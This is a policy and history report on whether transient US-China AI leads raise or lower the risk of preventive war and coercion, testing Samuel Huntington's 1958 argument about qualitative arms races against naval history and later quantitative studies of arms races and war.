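# Whether short-lived AI leads make preventive war and coercion less likely

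## The question and the terms it needs

The United States and China are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI), and one of them is usually somewhat ahead. A state's lead is the length of time by which its best AI is ahead of a rival's. Leads in AI have so far been months long, and strategists disagree about how such short leads affect the danger of war. The political scientist Samuel Huntington addressed a related question in 1958, when he argued that arms races in new kinds of weapons are less likely to end in war than races to build more weapons.

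A lead is transient if the rival will probably catch up soon. The state behind then only has to wait, and a war would harm it far more than a few months of inferiority. The state ahead has little time to use its position. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) mentions analysts who go further and think espionage could make any advantage short-lived.

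The opposite intuition rests on the possibility that the lead will grow. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) explains how this could happen. At some point AI systems may do most or all of the work of AI research. Progress would then depend on how good those systems are at research rather than on the skill of human experts. Whoever had the better systems would improve them faster, so even a small gap would widen until nobody could close it. A lead that grows because being ahead speeds up further progress is a compounding lead. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has said there is at least a possibility that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" (quoted in 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important*). A government that believed this of its rival might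 think the coming months were its last chance to prevent permanent subordination, which would be a stronger reason for war than being half a year behind.

Each intuition is reasonable if its premise holds, so much depends on which premise leaders believe. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, trace the danger of an all-out race to the expectation that the winner's advantage will be overwhelming and enduring. In a scenario exercise described in *Infinite Potential*, a study by the American research organisation RAND, participants considered what to do if China were first to cross the threshold to highly general AI. They wanted a quick way to find out whether such an advantage would last. How they judged the advantage affected how seriously they took options that might help American AI but undermine stability in a crisis.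 People in an exercise risk nothing, so this is weak evidence about real cabinets, but it suggests that leaders would consider early on how long a lead would last.

### Preventive war, pre-emptive attack and coercion

A preventive war is one that a state starts because it expects to be weaker later, even if its enemy is not planning an attack. Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 is a familiar example. Japan's leaders faced an oil embargo and a growing American navy, and they expected their chances to get worse with each month of delay. In *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, Levy (1987) proposed that the motive depends on how fast a state expects to decline, how much weaker than its rival it expects to become, and how likely it thinks a later war is.

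In a pre-emptive attack, by contrast, the attacker strikes because it thinks the enemy is about to attack. The usual example is Israel's destruction of the Egyptian air force in June 1967, after Egypt had massed troops in the Sinai, although historians dispute whether Egypt would have struck. The difference matters because, as Robert Jervis (1991) explains in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, theories of pre-emption compare the payoffs of striking first and striking second but leave out how good or bad a state expects continued peace to be. A state that is content and optimistic may not attack even when striking first would bring a large advantage, while one that expects its position to deteriorate badly can rationally attack for a slight advantage. Competition in AI mostly affects the factor these theories leave out, the value of staying at peace while a rival pulls ahead or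 catches up.

Preventive action can also stop short of war. Karl Mueller's chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) counts cyberattacks, sabotage and assassination as well as missile strikes. The possible targets he lists include data centres, chip factories, power supplies, researchers and the AI models themselves. He adds that a state in the lead might use the same means to preserve its advantage. It too may expect to grow weaker relative to a rival that is catching up.

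Coercion is the use of threats or limited force to make another state give something up or hold back. In October 1962, for example, the United States blockaded Cuba to make the Soviet Union withdraw its nuclear missiles from the island. In *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter*, Ruiz and Preble (2026) stress the difference between two kinds of coercion: deterrence, which aims to keep a rival from doing something, and compellence, which aims to make it change what it is already doing. A warning against invading Taiwan is deterrence, while a demand that a rival shut down its largest AI project would be compellence. To comply with that demand, the rival would have to give way in front of its own public and its allies.

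### Models, computing power and usable power

A lead in AI can be a lead in models, in the computing power behind them, or in the military and economic power that a state gets from both. In this report, "lead" alone means the number of months by which one state's most capable model is ahead of its rival's. The other two kinds of lead can last much longer or shorter.

Models are the easiest part of an AI lead to match, because a rival can train its own, learn from published research, or steal the files. Data centres are harder to match, because they can't be stolen that way and their chips, buildings and electricity take money and time to assemble. They also determine how much work a state's trained models can do. If two states had equally good models but one had ten times the computing power, it could run roughly ten times as many copies. In *AI and International Security*, a paper written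 at the AI company OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) say one large open question is whether such a state would also make scientific discoveries decisively faster. They also point out that total computing power can mislead, because a country whose capacity is scattered among many owners may be unable to use it in an emergency. They therefore suggest measuring how long a government would need to bring that capacity under national direction.

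Usable power takes the longest to develop. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon imagines an AI with brilliant ideas for drone swarms. People would still have to build the factories and settle the production processes. An army would then have to absorb the result, which would require thousands more decisions that many people would disagree about. Former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig made the same point to Pruet and colleagues, using the image of a diner sitting in front of a feast with his jaw wired shut.

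Such delays postpone a military advantage and can change how long it lasts. Suppose one state's AI is six months ahead and designs a superior drone swarm, which then takes three years to reach the troops. By then, the rival has had equally good AI for two and a half years. If the rival also needs three years, it fields its own swarm six months after the first state, so the military advantage lasts as long as the original lead. If it needs five years, the advantage lasts two and a half years. If it needs only two, it fields its swarm first, despite having been behind in AI. Mueller suggests something like this last possibility in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, where he writes that China might choose to be a "fast follower" that lets the Americans win the race to the technology, collects the results by espionage, and puts them to better use.

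Software is the main exception, because there is little to build. Jim Mitre of RAND told the US Senate Armed Services Committee in 2025 that advanced AI might find and exploit weaknesses in an enemy's cyberdefences so well that a first strike would leave the victim unable to retaliate in kind. A lead of a few weeks might be enough for such a strike, if the capability existed and the attacker trusted it to work.

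### AGI, decisive strategic advantage and conversion

Most writing on the subject concerns leads in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. Definitions vary in how much they require. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), requires human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks. Rendall and colleagues require performance at least as good as that of the most competent humans. Mueller's definition also includes the ability to improve itself autonomously. Because self-improvement could make a lead compound, a reader who accepts this definition has already accepted half of the argument that whoever reaches AGI first will stay ahead.

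A decisive strategic advantage is superiority large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, also require that the holder be able to sustain this position indefinitely, yet they allow that America's adversaries might expect such an American advantage to be temporary. It is therefore better to treat size and duration separately. A state could in principle be overwhelmingly strong for a year and ordinary afterwards, and what it did in that year would matter a great deal.

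Conversion means turning a temporary lead into an advantage that outlasts it. Amadori and colleagues describe the crudest method, in which a state with a decisive advantage could shut down all other AI programmes, by threat or by force, and so make its position permanent. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, adds a slower method, in which the leading state interferes with its rivals' AI development while it builds an economic, then an industrial and eventually a military advantage. Somebody has to choose conversion, whereas a compounding lead grows from the research itself, even if its holder never threatens anyone.

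CNAS finds that AGI would not automatically give a state geopolitical dominance, because the state would have to apply it to valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, which could sometimes be unworkable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that a decisive advantage may require a substantial lead, which would be hard to establish in practice. They do not find this very reassuring, because a government that believed its opponent was about to gain such an advantage would have strong incentives for sabotage or open attack, even if it was wrong.

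### What nuclear retaliation changes

The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and each can expect some of them to survive an attack and reach the attacker's cities. Strategists call this a second-strike capability. Before nuclear weapons, a state had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities, so the stronger side could hope to win with bearable losses. Now the weaker side can destroy the stronger side's cities even while its own army is losing. Fearon, in Kreps and colleagues, gives the example of North Korea, which has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a minuscule economy, but whose nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. Despite its superiority in warheads, tanks and soldiers, the United States has not compelled North Korea to give up its weapons programme. A state considering war over an AI lead must therefore weigh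 any gain against a real chance of losing its own cities.

Retaliation makes coercion riskier but does not rule it out. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which the bids are risks of nuclear war, so the side with more at stake can hold out against one with better armies. The danger comes largely from events that neither leadership controls. Jervis recalls that during the Cuban crisis a local Soviet officer had an American U-2 spy plane shot down against Moscow's wishes, which convinced President Kennedy that the situation was too dangerous to continue. Strategists also describe a stability-instability paradox, in which both sides are so sure that neither would start an all-out nuclear war that the threat of one no longer deters small provocations, and a state may feel free to try limited violence. Sabotage of a data centre could be one example. Sam Winter-Levy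 told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that nuclear deterrence "definitely doesn't end the possibility of coercion".

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, thinks a large AI lead might remove the threat of retaliation altogether. The attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads at nearly the same moment, or else build an almost perfect defence. Fearon doubts that any AI could give a government confidence in such an operation, because nobody can rehearse it under real conditions and the defender can add decoys or deliver bombs by other means, including smuggling. Patell and Guest also consider the technical conditions demanding. On present arguments Fearon has the better case, particularly for leads of months, since the leading state would have to design, build and deploy its means of disarming the rival before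 the rival caught up or took countermeasures. But his case concerns what an attacker could accomplish, and a frightened government might attack even without confidence that it would succeed.

### The four decisions

At any moment, the state behind can strike or wait, and the state ahead can exploit its lead or hold back. Pruet and colleagues sketch a similar choice between two nations. If the benefits of AI arrive gradually, the state behind loses by attacking and suffers nothing unacceptable by waiting. If they arrive abruptly and bring decisive advantage, waiting may leave it worse off than attacking would. Their sketch is limited, however, because the weaker nation is permanently behind and the stronger one chooses only between racing on and making an agreement. When a lead is transient, the state behind expects to be better off next year. The state ahead expects its relative position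 to decline, so it has the motive for preventive war as defined above.

The state that is behind could strike with anything from deniable sabotage to missiles, though in 2026 analysts disagreed about whether attacks on data centres would achieve enough to justify the danger. If it waits, it can still spy, copy and build. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either power going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over what looks like harmless research, but they think a state might risk war, as the United States did over Cuba, to keep a rival from gaining a decisive advantage.

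The state ahead could exploit its lead by making demands, attacking, or attempting conversion while it still can. Restraint is hard because the rival has to believe that the state ahead will hold back. Patell and Guest examine how the United States might credibly promise not to use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. A short lead helps somewhat, because adversaries who expect to catch up need to trust the promise only until they do.

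## Huntington's argument that rapid obsolescence makes arms races safer

Huntington (1958), in *Arms Races*, asked when an arms race is a prelude to war and when it is a substitute for one. He thought two maxims were each true some of the time: the old one that states wanting peace should prepare for war, and the newer one that arms races inevitably lead to war. Part of his answer was that races in new kinds of weapon are the less dangerous kind.

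Huntington defined an arms race as "a progressive, competitive peacetime increase in armaments" by two states or coalitions with conflicting purposes or mutual fears. Each side must arm because of the other, so a government that builds warships to relieve unemployment is not racing. He also excluded the growth of the US Navy in the 1880s and 1890s, which he thought was unrelated to any other country's fleet. The two sides must also disagree about the proper balance of strength between them. The challenger rejects the existing ratio and almost always demands parity or superiority. By this definition, AI competition is only partly an arms race, because companies would build much of the technology for their customers even without a foreign rival.

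In a quantitative arms race, rivals build more of the weapons they already have, while in a qualitative race they replace those weapons with new and more effective kinds. Most races contain some of each. Huntington thought every race starts as quantitative because the challenger begins by demanding a different ratio of forces. He thought the race becomes qualitative when one side introduces a new weapon that matters more than the old one.

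### A marathon and a series of dashes

Huntington compared a quantitative race to a marathon of unknown length. The state with more resources and determination pulls ahead and rarely loses its lead, and a state that has fallen well behind will probably never recover. The race ends when one or both are exhausted, or when the runner about to lose pulls out a gun and tries to kill the other. A qualitative race is more like a series of hundred-yard dashes, each from a fresh starting line, and superiority in quality, he wrote, "is always lost". A new weapon reduces the value of every older one, so the state with the larger stock loses the most, and both have to start building again.

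Huntington's argument also assumes that rivals of equal strength are less likely to fight. He stated this premise conditionally, saying that a qualitative race reduces the likelihood of war in so far as equality does. He had reason to be careful, since he also observed that some of the most stable balances in history were unequal. From 1865 to 1884, for example, France accepted a navy about two thirds as strong as Britain's, and neither country tried to change the ratio. That balance was stable because both governments found it acceptable. Frequent innovation may bring rivals closer to equality without making either more satisfied with the balance between them.

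New weapons also do little to even out a race if one side gets them years before the other. Huntington thought this seldom happened, because rivals tend to make the same inventions at about the same time. Before the First World War, private arms firms sold their products to any government, so the major powers drew on a common pool of knowledge. Governments later moved weapons research into secret laboratories, but scientists working separately on the same problem still tended to reach the same answer at about the same time. Each side in a race feared a technological breakthrough by the other, but Huntington thought recent experience gave this fear almost no support. He treated the American atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949 as an exception, because the United States had developed the bomb in an earlier war against different enemies.

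His other reason would apply even if one side invented a weapon first. By the 1950s a new weapon took several years to go from design to regular service in large numbers. News of it would leak in that time, and the rival could start its own programme before the inventor had enough weapons to decide a war. Huntington's example was the Confederate ironclad *Merrimack*, which destroyed two wooden warships at Hampton Roads in March 1862 and met an ironclad opponent the next morning. He wrote that it had been supreme for a day and could not have been supreme for longer. This part of the argument depends on slow production, so it is weakest for software.

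### Steam and iron, 1841 to 1866

The essay's longest example is the naval race between Britain and France. For nearly a century the French navy had employed about two thirds as many seamen as the British. In 1841 France suddenly raised the number almost to the British level. The race eased in 1848 and resumed when Napoleon III decided to build steam warships. In 1850 France launched the *Napoléon*, a 92-gun battleship with a screw propeller, and for two years Britain had no ship afloat that could match it.

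France then changed the weapon again. In 1858 it began to build ironclads, which were steam warships with iron armour that the guns of the day could not pierce. The first, the *Gloire*, had a wooden hull covered in four and a half inches of iron. Its designer, Dupuy de Lôme, promised that one such ship among a wooden fleet would be like a lion in a flock of sheep. The British Admiralty went on ordering wooden battleships until 1860 and launched its first ironclad, the *Warrior*, in December of that year, thirteen months after the *Gloire*. Huntington gives these counts of the two fleets, in which ships of the line are the battleships of the period:

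| Date | Type of ship | Britain | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1852 | Sailing ships of the line | 73 | 45 |
| 1858 | Sailing ships of the line | 35 | 10 |
| 1858 | Steam ships of the line | 29 | 29 |
| 1861 | Steam ships of the line | 53, and 14 building | 35, and 2 building |
| May 1861 | Ironclads built or building | 7 | 15 |
| February 1863 | Ironclads ready for action | 4, with 116 guns | 4, with 146 guns |
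| 1866 | Ironclads | 19 | 13 |

Twice in a decade France wiped out a large British advantage by changing the type of ship that determined naval strength, but Britain regained its lead both times. It was ahead by 53 to 35 in steam battleships within three years of parity, and it ended the ironclad race ahead by 19 to 13. British shipyards had thus restored a ratio close to the three to two that existed before the race began. Huntington can answer that the tendency towards equality grows stronger as innovation speeds up, and that Britain recovered only because no further French invention arrived in time. If so, his argument requires new weapons to appear faster than the richer side can outbuild its rival in each of them.

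The British delay was partly deliberate. Breemer (2011), in *The Great Race*, calls France the innovator and Britain the "quick follower". He quotes Sir Baldwin Walker, the head of British warship design, as saying that a country with such a large navy had no interest in making its ships obsolete until a foreign power forced it to. The naval historian Andrew Lambert, in *Politics, Technology and Policy-Making, 1859-1865*, adds that Britain could safely wait because its shipbuilding industry was far larger than the French one. Britain also had good intelligence, including detailed drawings of the new French ships, which the French hardly tried to hide.

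The French had little reason to hide their ironclads, because Napoleon III wanted to impress the British. According to Lambert, he hoped to redraw the map of Europe and built the ironclads to pressure Britain into supporting him. The ships were cheap and better suited to attacking the naval dockyard at Portsmouth than to fighting a fleet on the open sea. In 1860 the French ambassador in London warned that Britain would lose its dockyards if it did not back France over the union of the Danubian Principalities, in what is now Romania. France was trying to coerce Britain with an advantage that was likely to be brief. This may have had some success at first, since British naval weakness limited what the prime minister, Lord Palmerston, could do about Italy in 1859.

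Palmerston responded by building forts around the dockyards and, after some delay, ships. In February 1861 the Admiralty's professional members feared that France might command the Channel by the spring of 1862. The Duke of Somerset, their civilian chief, held off on the emergency measures they wanted until he knew more about how to build the new ships. He then had five half-built wooden battleships finished as ironclads and ordered three very large iron frigates. The first conversion was ready in 1863, two years before the first of the French ships it was meant to counter. Meanwhile, British gunmakers had learned to pierce French armour. Lambert dates the return of clear British superiority to 1864, slightly earlier than the essay does, and concludes that Britain could have outbuilt France at any time.

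His account supports the point about production time, since France never had enough ironclads for long enough to exploit them. It gives less support to the idea that the speed of innovation kept the peace. Neither country stood to gain from a war, and France had to expect the German powers to take advantage of one. Those reasons would have applied even if both navies had kept building the same wooden ships.

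Breemer also describes a drawback of rapid change that Huntington treats lightly. In the age of sail, a government could judge a rival's strength by counting its ships, and months of diplomatic tension usually gave it time to prepare. After 1850, it had to consider that some new combination of gun, engine and armour might suddenly win a war. Huntington argues that such fears were nearly always groundless, but governments and voters act on groundless fears too. He himself lists three invasion panics in Britain between 1847 and 1861, all of which led to demands for more armaments, though not to war.

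### The Dreadnought and the hydrogen bomb

When a new weapon becomes possible, the stronger side in an arms race can build it and make its own existing weapons less valuable, or wait and risk its rival building it first. For most of the nineteenth century the Royal Navy waited. In 1904 Admiral Sir John Fisher proposed instead that Britain build a battleship armed entirely with heavy guns, which would outclass every existing battleship, including Britain's own.

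The result was HMS *Dreadnought*, and many people in Britain thought that Fisher had made much of his own fleet obsolete. Britain had 63 older battleships to Germany's 26, or about five to two. By 1908 it had authorised twelve of the new type to Germany's nine, or four to three. The German navy had previously aimed only to be strong enough that Britain could not fight it without serious losses, but German planners could now hope for parity.

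Huntington thought Fisher was right, because another country would have built such a ship anyway. The United States authorised two similar vessels in March 1905, and Germany was moving in the same direction. Britain kept a head start in the new type by going first, and Germany's strength in it never rose above 64 percent of Britain's. Huntington concluded that because an inferior power has an incentive to innovate, the superior power has a reason to innovate first.

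The case fits less well with the idea that a new weapon restarts the race. Once the new type existed, the two countries competed to build more of it, and by 1912 Britain had won. Huntington suggests that if Germany had introduced a super-Dreadnought in 1909, Britain would have had to start again. But Britain began the first super-dreadnought, HMS *Orion*, in November 1909, and the older Dreadnoughts still counted for a good deal. Whether a new weapon restarts a race depends on how much of the old stock it makes useless. A better AI model can make its predecessor obsolete immediately, but the data centres remain useful because the new model runs in them too.

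The American debate of 1949 and 1950 about the hydrogen bomb followed a similar course. The United States was ahead in atomic bombs, as Britain had been in battleships. A small group of enthusiasts thought the new weapon was inevitable, while some statesmen and experts wanted to go slowly on moral or practical grounds. The government went ahead. Huntington thought Soviet behaviour proved it right, because a Soviet test followed the American one after only ten months. He wrote that in an arms race "what is technically possible" tends to become politically necessary.

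The ten-month figure overstates the evidence for Huntington's claim that rivals innovate together, because the device the Soviet Union tested in August 1953 had a more limited, single-stage design. The Soviet Union did not test a two-stage bomb, the kind the United States had exploded in November 1952, until November 1955. By that measure, the gap was three years, not much shorter than the four years between the first American and Soviet atomic tests. Three years was still short compared with the many years each side then spent building up its arsenal.

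### The burden at home

Huntington also argues that a quantitative race forces a government to move more and more money and men from civilian life into the armed forces. To win support for these sacrifices, the government arouses public hostility towards the enemy, which it can't easily calm again. Eventually the cost and strain of racing may seem worse than the risk of war. In August 1901 the president of Chile, which had spent years arming against Argentina, told the American minister that the hour had come "to either make use of her armaments or reduce them". The two countries chose to reduce them and signed an agreement the following year.

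In a qualitative race, a government instead has to decide how soon to replace old weapons with new ones, and it can pay for the new ones by giving up the old. Scientists and specialised firms do most of the work, so the public need not be much involved. Huntington called this a competition of elites rather than masses. He supported the claim about cost with British naval budgets, which fell from £12.8 million in 1859 to under £11 million in 1867, while ironclads were replacing wooden ships, and from £35.5 million in 1903-04 to £32.2 million in 1908-09, when the Dreadnought arrived. American military budgets also fell at first when the armed forces adopted nuclear weapons between 1953 and 1956.

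Huntington's choice of years favors his argument. France had given up the ironclad race by 1867, so the first comparison partly reflects the end of that race. The second stops just before 1909, when a scare about German shipbuilding led Britain to order four extra Dreadnoughts and naval spending began to climb again. However, Lambert largely agrees with Huntington about the cost of the new ships. Britain ordered about four ironclads a year for roughly £1 million, in place of wooden ships that would have cost at least £600,000, and the new ships needed smaller crews. Most of the extra money Palmerston raised went on fortifications and on forces in China, North America and elsewhere overseas.

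Lambert's evidence is much harder to reconcile with a competition of elites. In 1859 the British government raised income tax from five pence in the pound to nine to cover a deficit caused by defence spending. Palmerston's real aim was to act independently of France in European affairs, but few voters would have paid higher taxes for something so vague. He instead encouraged the public to fear a French invasion, and used that fear to get money for his forts. Thousands of men joined volunteer rifle companies. A race in new kinds of ship had stirred up the sort of popular feeling that Huntington associated with races in numbers, partly because Palmerston had encouraged it.

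### What Huntington concluded

Huntington concluded that war is more likely in the early phases of an arms race than in the later ones, and that a quantitative race is more likely than a qualitative one "to come to a definite end", whether in war, in an arms agreement or in victory for one side. Elsewhere in the essay he went further and said that the more quantitative a race is, the more likely war becomes. He never said that qualitative races are safe. He wrote that the qualitative race between the United States and the Soviet Union "may well be a most desirable form of competition", but he was comparing it with limited war and a repetition of the world wars.

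A peace agreement is also a definite end to an arms race. If constant innovation makes every definite end less likely, it prolongs the race and leaves the rivals exposed to accidents and crises for longer. Jeremy Stone, the director of the Federation of American Scientists, made this complaint in a 1987 commentary printed with Huntington's essay. He wrote that the chance of war might be low in any given year, but that two or three unnecessary decades of rivalry were a serious danger in themselves, because a small conflict or an unforeseen event might turn into a war nobody wanted.

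Huntington thought governments should agree to limit the number of weapons rather than try to stop innovation, partly because they can control numbers more easily than the course of science. He thought a ban on building and testing intercontinental missiles might be disastrous if it led the two sides to compete in aircraft and bases instead. The same reasoning would count against a ban on better AI models if the rivals responded by massing ordinary weapons. His recommendation depends on his claim that innovation itself makes war less likely, and the association he describes has another possible explanation.

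According to an editorial note in the 1987 reprint, quantitative races may end in war more often because states that meant to fight chose them. A government that seriously expects to fight soon needs as many weapons as it can get now, so it builds the kinds it already has, while one that expects years of peace has time for long research programmes. Huntington comes close to saying this himself when he remarks that a state that stopped innovating and multiplied its existing weapons would be giving a fairly clear sign that it intended to go to war. To the extent that this explanation is right, two states already close to war would gain no safety from competing in new technology.

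### Always beginning

The two conclusions are also in tension. Huntington thought that the danger of war was greatest in the opening phase of an arms race, when uncertainty is highest, and that it also rises just before military superiority passes from one side to the other. Yet he said that rapid innovation makes arms races "always beginning, never ending". If the opening phase is the most dangerous, a race that keeps beginning should be dangerous throughout.

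Huntington had good reasons to worry about the start of an arms race. When a challenger begins to arm, the other state has a motive for preventive war. Admiral Tirpitz, who built the German fleet before 1914, expected it to pass through a "danger zone" in which Britain might destroy it before it was ready. Some influential people in Britain did talk of such an attack, although the government never seriously considered one. Huntington thought Israel attacked Egypt in 1956 partly because Egypt was rebuilding its army with Soviet weapons. The threatened state may instead do nothing for years and then rush to catch up, as Britain and France did in the 1930s. The challenger may then decide to fight before it loses what it has gained. If a race gets past this period without war, each side gets used to the other's regular increases, and this regularity has a calming effect until a new weapon interrupts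 it.

Suppose, for illustration, that the opening phase of an arms race carries a 3 percent chance of war and the later years almost none. A race with one opening phase then carries a 3 percent chance in total, while a race with ten equally dangerous opening phases carries about 26 percent. For the ten together to be no more dangerous than the one, each would have to carry roughly a tenth of its risk.

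Huntington does not discuss the problem, but his essay offers a basis for a reply. An arms race begins with a political event, in which one state announces that it no longer accepts its place. A new weapon in the middle of a race need not reopen the dispute over that place. He says that the two sides keep roughly the same goals when the decisive weapon changes, and by then they know each other's aims, watch each other closely and are used to responding at once. Each contest over a new weapon also becomes shorter and smaller as innovation speeds up. A state that loses one has lost little and can hope to do better in the next, so it has much less reason to fight than a state that is about to fall behind for good.

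This reply is good as long as its assumptions hold, but Huntington's own cases show that they sometimes fail. The Dreadnought raised the German navy's ambition from a fleet that could inflict serious losses on Britain's to one that might equal it. The losers of a round also have to believe that there will be another, and that nothing irreversible will happen to them before it starts. Britain could believe this in 1861 because of its shipyards. A government that feared a compounding lead would not, because it would expect its rival's advantage to grow with every round.

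Stone argued that Huntington's case also assumed that the side in the lead would not press its advantage. He was criticising the conservatives around President Reagan, who in the 1980s welcomed a technological contest with the Soviet Union because they expected the United States to win. Huntington's essay seemed to give them reason not to worry about the danger. Stone pointed out that the Soviet Union might win a round, through the skill of its scientists, an economic crisis in the West or Western loss of interest. When the West was ahead, the Soviet Union could simply wait until it caught up, but the ruthless Soviet leaders whom the conservatives feared might press their own advantage before the West could do the same.

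The objection applies to any state whose superiority is about to expire. Huntington's best defence is again that weapons take time to produce, and a government can't press an advantage with weapons it has not yet built. The French case partly supports both sides. Napoleon III did not wait for Britain to catch up, and his ambassador was making threats in 1860, when France had only just launched its first ironclads. But over the next four years, British shipbuilding, forts and guns left France unable to carry out those threats.

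## How the argument fares against past arms races

Huntington's essay lists thirteen arms races, starting with the Anglo-French naval race, and gives dates that he admitted might seem arbitrary. The editor of the 1987 reprint, not Huntington, sorted the races into qualitative and quantitative, crediting Charles Fairbanks of Johns Hopkins University and others. The editor also added how each race had ended.

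| Race | Dates | Kind | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| France and Britain, naval | 1840–1866 | Quantitative, later qualitative | Petered out |
| France and Germany, land | 1874–1894 | Quantitative | Petered out |
| Britain against France and Russia, naval | 1884–1904 | Quantitative | Petered out |
| Argentina and Chile, naval | 1890–1902 | Both | Arms agreement |
| Britain and Germany, naval | 1898–1912 | Quantitative, later qualitative | Petered out |
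| France and Germany, land | 1911–1914 | Quantitative | First World War |
| Britain and United States, naval | 1916–1930 | Both, then quantitative | Arms agreement |
| Japan and United States, naval | 1916–1922 | Both | Arms agreement |
| France and Germany, land | 1934–1939 | Quantitative | Second World War |
| Soviet Union and Germany, land | 1934–1941 | Quantitative | Second World War |
| Germany and Britain, air | 1934–1939 | Both | Second World War |
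| United States and Japan, naval | 1934–1941 | Quantitative | Second World War |
| Soviet Union and United States, nuclear | 1946– | Basically qualitative | Still running in 1987 |

The list gives Huntington only weak support. Of the twelve races that had ended by 1987, six were purely quantitative, and four of those ended in war. The other six also involved new kinds of weapon, and only one of them, the air race between Germany and Britain, ended in war. With so few cases, a split at least this favourable to him would turn up about one time in eight even if the kind of race made no difference.

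Even that calculation is generous, because it treats the five wars as separate events. Four of them were parts of the Second World War, and Germany was a racer in three of those four. Hitler's aims probably explain those three outcomes better than the mix of old and new weapons on each side. The list also includes no finished race that was mainly qualitative. The Soviet-American race ended a few years later without a war between the two countries, but both had nuclear weapons, which gave them a strong reason to avoid war in any kind of race.

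The outcomes depend on when one considers a race to have ended. The table lists the Anglo-German naval race as having petered out in 1912, but the two countries were at war two years later. Counting it as a race that ended in war would raise the total for races with a qualitative element from one war in six to two in six.

The editor also saw some support for Huntington's claim that long races are safer. Races that ended in war lasted about five years on average, those that ended in an agreement lasted about ten, and those that petered out lasted twenty. Part of this pattern arises because war cuts a race short. The Franco-German race of 1911 might have lasted twenty years if war had not come in 1914.

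### A test on the Soviet-American race

Colonel Richard Jennings of the US National War College tested Huntington's thesis on the largest qualitative race on the list while it was still under way. Scholars had been using the term "arms race" without saying how fast a state had to arm to be in one, so Jennings (1974), in *The US/Soviet Arms Competition*, set thresholds. In a quantitative race, armaments had to grow by an average of at least 5 percent a year for three years, and the rival had to match the increase soon afterwards. In a qualitative race, new kinds of weapon had to replace the old ones about every five years. He thought this was very fast, since such changes had come every ten or twenty years before the Second World War.

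He then charted defence spending, troop numbers and nuclear forces from 1945 to 1973. He measured spending and troops both in absolute terms and relative to each country's economy or population. Because quantitative races were supposed to go with rising fear, he used opinion polls to track how many Americans expected war with the Soviet Union. He had no such polls for the Soviet side, and most of his figures for Soviet forces were Western estimates.

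By these measures the two countries ran an intense quantitative race from 1949 to 1953 and perhaps a moderate one from 1961 to 1968. The qualitative race went on throughout. Jennings counted six revolutionary changes in long-range nuclear forces in 28 years, from the first atomic bombers to missiles that each carried several separately aimed warheads. As the competition shifted towards quality, relations became calmer. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the Soviet Union rose from 5 percent in 1954 to 34 percent in 1973. Jennings concluded that the evidence tended to support Huntington.

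He called this support qualified because other things could have made Soviet policy less warlike. The Soviet Union had to concentrate forces on its border with China, and by later in the period each superpower could destroy the other with nuclear weapons. Another difficulty is that, in his own results, some of the quickest changes in weapons came around 1950, when American fear of war was highest, so innovation was rapid in both the tense years and the calm ones. The superpowers did not go to war with each other in either, so the study could at most explain changes in tension.

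Jennings also found that the two kinds of race were hard to separate. Each revolutionary weapon set off a new race in numbers, which lasted until the next such weapon arrived. For instance, putting several warheads on each missile was a technical advance that also multiplied the number of warheads the United States could deliver. When the Soviet Union was behind in quality, it sometimes tried to compensate with quantity. If this is typical, a state that expects to be behind in a new technology for only a year or two may still spend that time building more of its other weapons.

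### Do arms races lead to war at all?

Judging whether arms races are dangerous requires comparing rivals who raced with rivals who didn't. The political scientist Michael Wallace made such a comparison in *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979), which examined which serious disputes between major powers escalated to war. For each country in a dispute, he fitted a smooth curve to its arms spending to find how fast that spending had been rising. He then multiplied the two countries' rates to get an index that would be high only if both had been arming rapidly.

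Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 escalated to war, compared with 3 of the 71 that did not follow one. Wallace concluded that an arms race was at least an early warning that a dispute might escalate.

Critics questioned both the index and the sample. Multiplying the two countries' rates of spending growth does not fully exclude one-sided build-ups. A pair in which one country raises spending by 50 percent and the other by 2 percent gets the same score as a pair in which both raise it by 10 percent. The sample also split the world wars into many pairs of countries and counted each as a separate war, much as the list of thirteen races does.

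Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, tried to replicate Wallace's finding with disputes among major powers from 1816 to 1970, using a different index and coding the cases differently. He found no relationship between arms races and escalation. Only 25 percent of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up became wars, compared with 82 percent in Wallace's study, which is a serious challenge to the finding. Almost 77 percent of the wars had no such build-up before them, but this is weaker evidence against it because most of the disputes had none either.

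Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, then tested the competing measures of an arms race on the competing sets of disputes. She found a positive and statistically significant link between arms races and escalation to war in every combination, and the link held when she removed the controversial pairs of states from the world wars. In one comparison, which used Diehl's measure, 14 of 53 disputes with an arms race became wars (26 percent), compared with 17 of 204 without one (8 percent). War was about three times as likely in disputes with an arms race, although most of those disputes still ended without war.

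Sample also checked what followed the disputes that both Wallace and Diehl had recorded as arms races without escalation. Many involved countries that were at war with each other within five years. The Anglo-German naval race shows that a race may appear to have ended safely only because the observer stopped watching too soon.

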